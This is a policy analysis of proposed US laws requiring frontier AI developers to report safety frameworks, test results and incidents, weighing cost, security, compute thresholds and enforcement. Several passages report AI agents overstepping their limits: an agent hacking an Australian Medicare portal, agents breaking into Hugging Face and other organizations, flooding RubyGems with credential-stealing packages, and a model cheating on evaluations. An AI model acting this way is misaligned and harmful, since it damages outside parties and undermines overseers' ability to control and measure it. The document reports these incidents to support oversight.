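Recent deadlines have worked less well. Early in 2026, both houses held hearings on changing the Toxic Substances Control Act and renewing the Environmental Protection Agency's power to collect fees under it. Mondaq reports that, with the midterm elections approaching, Congress postponed the changes and extended the fee power to 11 December. Congress has also passed three short extensions of the DPA since it lapsed. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that a short extension can give members more time to consider amendments, while one of five or six years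 may save them work. But if Congress keeps using that time to pass another extension, the law goes unreviewed and companies and officials remain unsure what will happen at the next deadline.

A short sunset would also waste much of the effort of setting up the reports. If the FRONTIER Act had a three-year limit and became law on 1 March 2027, it would expire on 1 March 2030, when large developers would have had public frameworks for only two years. Some IVOs might not deliver their first assessments until mid-2029, so Congress would have less than a year of assessments from them. A seven-year limit would allow more than four years of assessments. The sponsors could also count the limit from the date the main duties begin, instead of from enactment.

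Even a sunset date many years away makes it easier for opponents to end the reports, since they only need to block a renewal or wait for Congress to run out of time. A mandatory review would be safer if Congress wants to keep the reports but update their contents.

An end date makes more sense for the limits on state law. If the federal rules turned out to be weak, those limits would stop states from making up for it. Once the limits expired, states could act without waiting for Congress to pass a better law.

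### Prospects of enactment

Every bill that has not passed both houses will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors when Obernolte introduced it. By mid-November it had 11, from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But it is very unlikely to pass this year, because the House committees considering it do not appear to have voted on it, and Congress also has to finish the annual defense bill and fund the government beyond 11 December.

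Democrats will control both houses in January and have political reasons to act. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, a spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said he wanted an AI agenda ready for January. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, listed strong requirements for outside evaluation among his priorities. Ted Cruz, whose talks on a Senate bill stalled in September, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

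Democrats have not agreed on who should write the bill. Hickenlooper proposed a special Senate committee on AI, but other senior Democrats did not commit to the idea. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel to protect their own authority.

They also disagree about how strictly to regulate AI developers. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has written a framework that would require developers to report incidents promptly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Senators who support incident reporting may be unwilling to vote for a pause.

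Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, and Democrats could not override his veto without dozens of Republican votes. He might accept reporting duties in return for strong limits on state AI laws, which he has sought since at least December 2025. Trahan's revised bill would leave stricter state laws in place, so it offers him weaker limits than the July version.

Congress could also attach the reports to a bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto, such as the annual defense bill, which it used to renew the DPA in December 2025. Trump could still veto it, as he did the defense bill in December 2020, partly because that bill did not repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits. Congress overrode that veto.

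If the FRONTIER Act became law in this way in December 2027, large developers would have to publish their frameworks by December 2028, a few weeks before Trump's term ends. Most of the reports would go to officials chosen by his successor. If nothing passed before his term ended, a new President taking office on 20 January 2029 could send out a survey by mid-April, provided the DPA was in force. A statute enacted in March 2029 with the same one-year delay would not require frameworks until March 2030.

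## The case for mandatory reporting

Developers already publish some of their safety tests and let federal officials run others, so supporters of a reporting law have to explain what it would add. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some frontier models pose risks that a government must be able to act on.
2. Developers know things about those models that the government does not.
3. Developers will not reliably disclose those things unless the law requires it.
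4. The government can use what it learns.

The argument depends on all four premises. For example, if officials could not use the reports, it would not matter how much information developers had withheld.

### Risks that call for government action

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a government website in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had not told it to break into anything. A month later, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

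These cases are good evidence of what models can do without instructions, but they did little lasting damage. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. A skeptic can fairly reply that mass-casualty disasters have been predicted but have not happened.

Some developers share the worry. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, who does not believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed. Although AI companies have a commercial reason to make their products sound powerful, they have much less reason to admit that they cannot fully control those products.

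The risks also fall on outsiders. The Australian agency that runs the portal had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful supplier. Courts can make a company pay for harm afterward, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that liability does not undo a biological attack or a loss of control. That is a strong reason for some government role, though it does not settle how large the role should be. A duty to report needs less proof of danger than a power to block a release, since one purpose of the reports is to find out how dangerous the models are.

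### Knowledge that officials lack

OpenAI, not Australian officials, discovered the Medicare breach. It did so in a retrospective review of what Information Age describes as billions of agent evaluation and training runs, and nobody outside the company has those records.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law published on 2 June, says policymakers have limited visibility into progress toward recursive self-improvement. A letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others goes further, saying that neither lawmakers nor the public have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. That claim is too strong, because CAISI has tested some unreleased models, though it sees only what companies agree to show it.

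Developers' knowledge has limits too. OpenAI took almost two months to notice the Medicare breach and could not have reported it before then. Khan adds that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer observe incidents involving the copies other people run. The government also has classified knowledge of weapons and foreign adversaries that no company can match, so a developer might not recognize how serious a worrying test result is. Reports would give officials much of the information they lack, but officials would still need to test the models themselves for some dangers.

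### Late disclosures

In 2026, developers disclosed several incidents months after they happened:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 |
| OpenAI agents shared files over the public internet during a task meant to use only local files | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
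| Anthropic models broke into three organizations during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Google's Gemini hacked several systems by guessing login details | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| An OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026, in an email to the agency |

The Indian Express describes the first two incidents and says Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how Gemini got in.

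A long gap does not prove that a company was hiding something, because it may have discovered the incident late. AFP reported that Anthropic had only recently discovered its breaches. In the Medicare case, the dates are precise enough to separate slow detection from slow disclosure:

- **18 June:** The agent hacks the portal. In Australia it is already early on 19 June.
- **By 12 August, 55 days later:** OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
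- **10 September, another 29 days later:** OpenAI emails the agency, Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

OpenAI attributed the last 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was less defensive before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

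A reporting deadline could have shortened only those 29 days. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 15 August if the model passed the compute threshold and the breach counted as a loss of control. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have required one by 19 August if the Commerce Department had designated the model. Under either bill, the department would have received the report and then had to decide whether to tell Australia. To shorten the first 55 days, Congress would have to make companies look for incidents as well as report them.

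The table is also biased because it can include only incidents that eventually became public, so nobody can use it to calculate how often developers stay silent. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion within a day of discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

In Europe, a legal duty to report has not guaranteed that developers do so. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach to the AI Office.

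LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the explanation. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers outcomes such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission says the duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines do not bind companies. A vague duty can leave officials with almost as little information as they would have without one, which strengthens the case for listing observable events in a US law, as LawAI has proposed for California.

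### What developers publish unasked

Developers also disclose a lot voluntarily. Leading companies began publishing safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits, before any law required them. California has required similar documents since January 2026, so later ones are weaker evidence of what companies would disclose voluntarily.

Outside evaluators publish reports too. In August METR released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, its account of the Hugging Face intrusion. In September Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator inside the company could learn of a breach before executives decide whether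 to disclose it. How much this helps officials depends largely on whether the evaluator can tell them without the company's permission.

The quality of disclosure varies widely. Bullock says that xAI satisfies California's law with a framework that gives only a cursory description of its safeguards, while its competitors typically provide much more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, measures a broader kind of openness. It gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, on subjects such as training data, computing power, model tests and how people use the product.

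The index's average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Most leading frontier developers scored in the middle. Part of the fall may be because the researchers added new companies and made the test harder by changing some indicators. Many of the indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. The index is good evidence that voluntary disclosure is uneven and can get worse, but it cannot show whether a company would report a stolen model.

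On 16 September OpenAI tried to set a standard for disclosing failures. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, it promised regular reports on models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, and published the first six. Any employee can flag a case for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives targets of six business days for cases ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline.

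The most serious incidents are therefore likely to have the weakest reporting commitment. OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone into the complex category, according to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. Cases that affect outsiders also go there, although Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The first six reports did not appear to include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks.

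Competition gives companies a reason to delay reporting breaches. A developer that reports a breach promptly gets bad headlines, while a rival that keeps quiet about a similar one looks safer than it is. A law that binds all developers removes much of this disadvantage. It also prevents a company from abandoning its disclosure policy when the policy becomes inconvenient.

The claim that developers will not disclose reliably is therefore much better supported for failures than for test results. Most leading companies publish some test results when they release a model, but they have been slower to report failures in models that outsiders could not see. A legal deadline would help most with reporting those failures.

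### What CAISI could do with the reports

CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models than any other federal body, but it is very small. According to AP's 8 November report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

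CAISI's leadership has been unstable. One director lost the job within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think it might bring the center more influence and money.

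CAISI has produced useful work. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American frontier models tested to follow malicious instructions. But AP reports that CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. Without published evaluations, outsiders cannot judge how good its recent work is or whether anyone acts on it.

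Reading reports takes far fewer people than testing models. If five large developers each sent a quarterly summary of their internal risks, officials would receive 20 a year. If two analysts each spent a week on every summary, that would take 40 weeks of work a year, less than one full-time job. Checking the summaries against the models would take much more work. Khan expects the main costs to be expert staff, whom AI companies can pay far better, and secure facilities for classified tests.

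Congress could provide the money. The Great American AI Act draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law. But under the FRONTIER Act most reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and the bill includes no dedicated funding for that office.

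Bullock thinks the federal government's present weakness is a reason to start now. He argues that serious federal intervention may become necessary within ten years, and possibly within two, and that the government cannot build the expertise for it in a few months. He admits that Secretary Lutnick has signaled skepticism about AI safety, but he thinks the Trump administration may become more willing to act as evidence of danger builds, and that a law would give it better powers if it did. This is a good argument for starting with modest duties that officials can handle. It is a weaker argument for replacing state laws immediately, because the states' rules already work to some extent and the federal office does not yet exist.

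Agencies need more than money to get reports to someone who can act. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident only after nine days. The FRONTIER Act would require a dedicated channel for incident reports, which should prevent the delay in noticing them, but officials would still need rules on whom to alert and how quickly.

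### Whether compulsion makes companies less frank

Opponents can accept most of this and still argue that a legal duty would give the government worse information, because officials could end up with more documents but fewer candid conversations. Companies already give CAISI some models with their safeguards removed because they expect something useful in return. Under a law with penalties of up to $1 million a day, lawyers would check every sentence before it left the company. An engineer who might have called a CAISI tester about strange behavior would wait for the lawyers to decide whether it was a reportable incident.

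This is plausible, and OpenAI's email to Services Australia offers some support for it. The company explained how its model had run commands on the server without an account or password and what the model had read, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI was fairly frank, but it sent the email 84 days after the breach.

A government can probably combine mandatory reporting with protected voluntary reporting, as the US does in aviation. US aircraft operators must notify federal investigators of accidents immediately. Pilots can also report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA program and generally avoid penalties for them. LawAI suggests that European officials could likewise protect AI companies that report incidents, or at least treat those that report consistently as acting in good faith. Moran's bill has a similar protection, but the FRONTIER Act does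 not.

The worry about frankness is thus a better argument for protecting companies that report than for leaving reports voluntary. Protection might let a careless company escape a penalty it deserved, but officials also cannot penalize a company for an incident they never learn about. Congress could also keep CAISI's voluntary agreements alongside a short list of incidents that companies must report, so that testers could still talk informally with engineers.

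### Supporters of a legal duty

OpenAI's June blueprint would require companies to test their models for severe risks, publish frameworks and transparency reports, protect unreleased model weights and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also pay for a yearly audit. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release, and developers would have to publish the findings and their response. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that Trump's order, issued the same week, put the NSA in charge of evaluating risks, whereas OpenAI wants a civilian agency to do it.

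CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release anyway. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also asks why Congress should create a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier laboratories, which government staff could assess.

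OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents covers only "deployed models". The agent that hacked the Medicare portal 16 days after the proposal was internal, so OpenAI might not have had to report the hack under its own plan. By October, Kwon was telling the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

In return for these duties, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard. A single set of rules would be convenient for OpenAI, and the cost of audits and evaluations would burden smaller rivals more. OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that a reporting duty would severely harm frontier developers, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's version would protect the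 public well.

In June, Anthropic asked for more than mandatory reporting. Khan describes its proposal as a testing system modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed the tests. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would require a judge's approval before the government could do so.

Twenty organizations and five individuals signed the coalition letter of 16 September, the day OpenAI published its voluntary framework. They include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as Alex Bores. They asked the Senate for three things:

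- safety standards that the government sets and can enforce;
- mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models and of how companies develop them;
- a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

The signatories argue that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards, so most of the bills now before Congress would give them only part of what they want. They do not ask for a list of reports like the one in the FRONTIER Act. They also want to keep state laws, which OpenAI wants to replace.

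## Objections to mandatory reporting

The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September thinks reports are too weak without binding standards. Trade groups and free-market economists object instead that reporting would cost too much. Other critics doubt that the government could keep the reports safe, that compute identifies the right models, or that test scores measure what they appear to measure.

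### Cost and delay

On 14 September 2026 President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trade groups argue that preparing for audits would take engineers' time away from improving models while American developers are competing with Chinese ones. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a tech trade group, said the audits in the June draft could also put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

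There is very little evidence on what reporting costs. California's law has been in force for eleven months, but no developer appears to have published its compliance costs. The public reports may add little cost for companies that already disclose the required information in system or model cards. Those companies count as complying with that part of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This does not apply to the confidential reports on internal use.

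The federal figures are all estimates for the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024. BIS estimated that the reports would take each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded that official estimates tend to be too low, but for this rule ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was close to it. He admits that all such estimates are "heroic".

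Rinehart also cites a payments executive who put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year for each company. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework and an audit only from companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. The executive's highest figure is about 0.25% of that annual spending. The estimates in the billions in Rinehart's article are for California privacy rules that could apply to more than 52,000 businesses.

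None of these figures includes outside audits, which would probably cost more than the paperwork. A $5 million audit would equal 1.5 percent of that company's yearly AI spending. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost to private companies after a committee approves it, but no committee appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act.

The largest number in the debate is CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it is an argument against having many different state laws and does not measure the cost of one federal reporting law.

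CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on smaller businesses, some of which might leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, answers that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). That is true today, but a startup that trained a model above the threshold would still have to file transparency and incident reports.

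#### Waiting for permission or for an assessor

Delaying a release could cost a developer far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day, holding it back for 21 days, as Warner's bill might require, would postpone $210 million in sales. But that cost comes from testing before release rather than from reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so the report need not delay the release.

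A review before release also delays sales more than research, because the company can keep training its next model while officials test the current one. And since August 2023, China has required its own companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The argument about China is therefore strongest against long or open-ended reviews and weak against reports.

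A shortage of assessors is a more realistic source of delay. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares the FRONTIER Act to a bridge-inspection law under which only three firms can inspect and each appointment takes nine months. It acknowledges that only very large developers would need a licensed assessor (IVO).

The U.S. House of Representatives text favors existing companies over new ones. The first very large developers have a year to hire an IVO, but a developer that qualifies later has only 90 days, even if no IVO can take new clients. If a company passed both financial tests on 1 June 2031, it would have to hire an IVO by 30 August or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors could fix this by letting the Under Secretary extend the deadline when no IVO is available.

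### Theft from the government

A company that reports confidential information to the government creates a second copy of it, which officials may protect less well than the company does. A single breach of government records could expose several competitors at once.

In January 2024 hackers broke into a government system that held similar reports, the vulnerability assessments and security plans that federal law had required high-risk chemical plants to submit. The law had expired six months earlier, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still had the files. CISA had encrypted them and found no evidence that the hackers had copied any, but it warned companies that the hackers might have seen them. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

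How much a breach would matter depends on what the government had collected:

| What a thief takes | What the thief could do | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of test results | Learn which dangers the developer found, much of which may already be public | Not long |
| Full test records | Reuse prompts that got past the safeguards, or copy any correct steps toward a weapon | Until the developer blocks the prompts; indefinitely for the weapon |
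| Account of how the developer guards its weights | Plan a theft | Until the developer changes its defenses |
| Model weights | Run the model without safeguards and train it further | For as long as the model is still dangerous |

The risk of theft is a weak objection to reporting summaries but a very strong objection to handing over model weights. Suppose a developer's weights have a 5 percent chance of being stolen each year. If the government holds a copy with the same, independent risk, the yearly chance that at least one copy is stolen rises to almost 10 percent. If one agency holds five developers' weights in one place, a single theft could take all five.

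Full test records are the hardest case, because the same details make them useful to both officials and thieves. Officials could read the most dangerous records on the developer's premises, as the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors may have to, and take away only their own conclusions. This would make it harder to compare companies or recheck a result later, but few tests produce records that dangerous. Records of how well a model finds ordinary software flaws, for example, are much less dangerous than records containing a working method for growing a virus.

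The FRONTIER Act protects some documents better than others. The Under Secretary must limit incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and must set up a secure way to receive IVO reports. Neither rule covers the unredacted copies of transparency reports, which could contain details a company removed because they were too dangerous to publish. One added sentence could extend the need-to-know rule to them. S. 2938 needs more changes, since it would let the Energy Department collect model weights without a security standard or deletion date.

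### Compute as a measure of danger

GPT-5 was more capable than its predecessor at OpenAI, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train. OpenAI appears to have started with a smaller model and put more of its effort into post-training, the further training that follows the main run. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly rated GPT-4.5 as the more capable one.

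The GPT-5 example supports the critics' main point that a developer can make a better model without crossing a higher compute threshold. However, GPT-5 may still have used 10^26 operations or more, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs. Over several years, the most capable models have also tended to use the most compute.

The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by adding post-training to a model's total. It leaves at least three other gaps:

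- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold, and the definition does not appear to count the compute behind the large model. Even OpenAI could probably release such a model without a transparency report.
- **Longer thinking.** Many models do better when they spend more compute on each answer. None of that is training compute.
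- **Specialized models.** A frontier model must be trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model trained only on DNA would fall outside the bill however much compute it used, whereas Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for such models.

The sponsors clearly knew about distillation, because an emergency order against one model also covers later models trained in substantial part on its answers. They could use similar wording in the definition.

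#### The one-way threshold

The Under Secretary can raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even if evidence shows that a lower threshold would better meet the instruction to set each one at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk.

The bill's built-in review also favors raising the threshold. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons, but the bill doesn't require anyone to consider whether the threshold has become too high. California's legislature would also have to vote to change who its law covers, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a role for the state's technology department in advising the legislature on changes. Congress could at least require the same advice from the Under Secretary.

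One argument for the one-way rule is that companies can plan around a threshold that never falls. The rule also prevents an official who dislikes small developers from suddenly bringing hundreds of them under the act. A limited power to lower the threshold, perhaps to no less than 10^25 operations and with a year's notice, would keep most of that certainty.

Other bills rely less on compute. Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department designate dangerous models. These approaches could cover a distilled model or a biology model, but somebody must test a model, or at least know about it, before deciding that it qualifies. The best approach is probably to use compute as the automatic trigger and add a power to designate smaller models that prove dangerous.

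### Misleading test scores

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

A simplified example shows how scoring can matter this much. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks. It completes 40 honestly, fails 30, and gets the other 30 marked as correct by exploiting a flaw in the test:

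| Treatment of the 30 cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 percent |
| Leave them out | 57 percent |
| Count them as successes | 70 percent |

The model's success rate is below 50 percent in the first row and above it in the other two. If that rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, changes like these can greatly shift the task length at which it reaches 50 percent.

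A reader who saw only one of the figures would think that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle either about a day and a half of skilled work (11.3 hours) or almost seven weeks (270 hours). Either figure would be misleading, and METR did not consider them robust. Neither shows that the model cheats, which may be the most important finding for safety. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

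Critics can fairly ask what officials would gain from collecting such numbers. Commenting on OpenAI's June blueprint, Khan points out that it depends on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet. She expects that developing them will take years.

This problem is a reason to require more detail. A time horizon does not measure catastrophic risk directly, but developers also have to decide how to treat cheating when they test a model's hacking ability. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish the results of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which the sponsors hope will help others verify the developers' claims. But nobody can check a result such as 11.3, even in that format, without knowing how the developer treated cheating.

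The bill's ban on knowingly conveying a false impression would help in extreme cases, but it might not cover a company that honestly preferred one scoring method and did not mention the others. The Under Secretary could write rules requiring companies to report, with each score, the scoring method, the number of attempts, how many of those attempts involved cheating by the model, and the results under any other reasonable method. That would add perhaps a page to each report.

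Fixed test methods would make companies easier to compare, but they would go out of date quickly and developers could train their models to pass them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical standards to licensed assessors. An IVO must explain in its plan how its methods will keep pace with the technology. Leaving the standards to assessors seems right for judging a company's safeguards. The rules for disclosing test scores can stay the same even as the tests change.

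### Reports without standards

The last objection, made mostly by people who want stronger regulation, is that a company could publish a framework, pass its yearly audit and report every test accurately, and still release a dangerous model. The reports might even make matters worse if Congress, customers and the public took them as proof of safety and stopped asking for anything more.

When the June draft came out, a safety group said it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, also questioned whether documentation and audits, which the draft relied on instead of government approval, would be enough for risks that are hard to anticipate.

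Disclosure can change companies' behavior even when they have no standard to meet. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report the amounts of toxic chemicals they release, and reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Other regulations and changes in how companies counted explain some of that fall. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because people living near a factory can understand tons of a named chemical far more easily than a model's score on a virology test.

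Several bills in Congress go beyond reporting:

| Bill | Duty beyond reporting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Follow a framework that meets a federal minimum, and obey emergency orders | Developers can reject an IVO's advice unless Commerce writes rules against it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut a system down | No test before release |
| S. 2938 | Take part in Energy Department testing before deployment | A model does not have to pass |
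| S. 5061 | Give the NSA access before release | The NSA's guidance is voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | Generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment | The developer can go ahead if the NSA misses its deadline |

The American AI Security Act addresses the objection most directly because it attaches consequences to a bad result. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, has said that outside audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X. He and Mike Lawler also announced a Stop Rogue AI Act in September. WLRN reports that it would have NIST develop ways to find, track and control AI agents and verify who built them. H.R. 8094 and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act contain almost nothing except reporting duties, so the objection applies fully to them.

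#### The influence of large companies

The newsletter cites Washington Examiner reporting that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act. Critics see this as another case of large companies helping to write rules that they can afford to follow but their rivals cannot. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling", and the leaders of two unions called it a giveaway to the AI industry.

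The industry is not united behind the bill, though. NetChoice attacked the draft's audits, and CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Sam Liccardo told a reporter that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena). A large developer's support for a clause is therefore a reason to read it carefully, but does not show that the clause is bad. The limits on state law deserve the most suspicion because they relieve companies of duties instead of adding them.

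Companies could also gain influence through the assessors who examine them. A commentary in Accounting Today supports the use of licensed assessors but calls for them to be more independent, because the companies they examine would pay them directly. The FRONTIER Act bans fees that depend on the result for compliance auditors but not for IVOs, although it requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs.

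Even a fixed fee would leave assessors with a reason to be lenient. Very few companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so each assessor would have few clients, and one with three clients of equal size would lose a third of its income if one of them left. The threat of losing its license discourages leniency, but a client can leave long before a catastrophe exposes a bad assessment. Congress could have developers pay into a common fund and let the Under Secretary assign the assessors.

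#### Staff to act on the reports

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that without federal workers to enforce it the June draft would be "just words on paper". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar criticism of the draft's successor, and the text supports it. The Under Secretary for AI Security first appears in the list of definitions, which says the Secretary of Commerce will appoint the official. No other section establishes an office or specifies how many staff it would have.

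Whistleblowers could make up for some of this, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives them no way to report violations. The confidential channel covers only safety incidents, so an employee who knew the company had skipped a test promised in its framework could not use the channel to report it.
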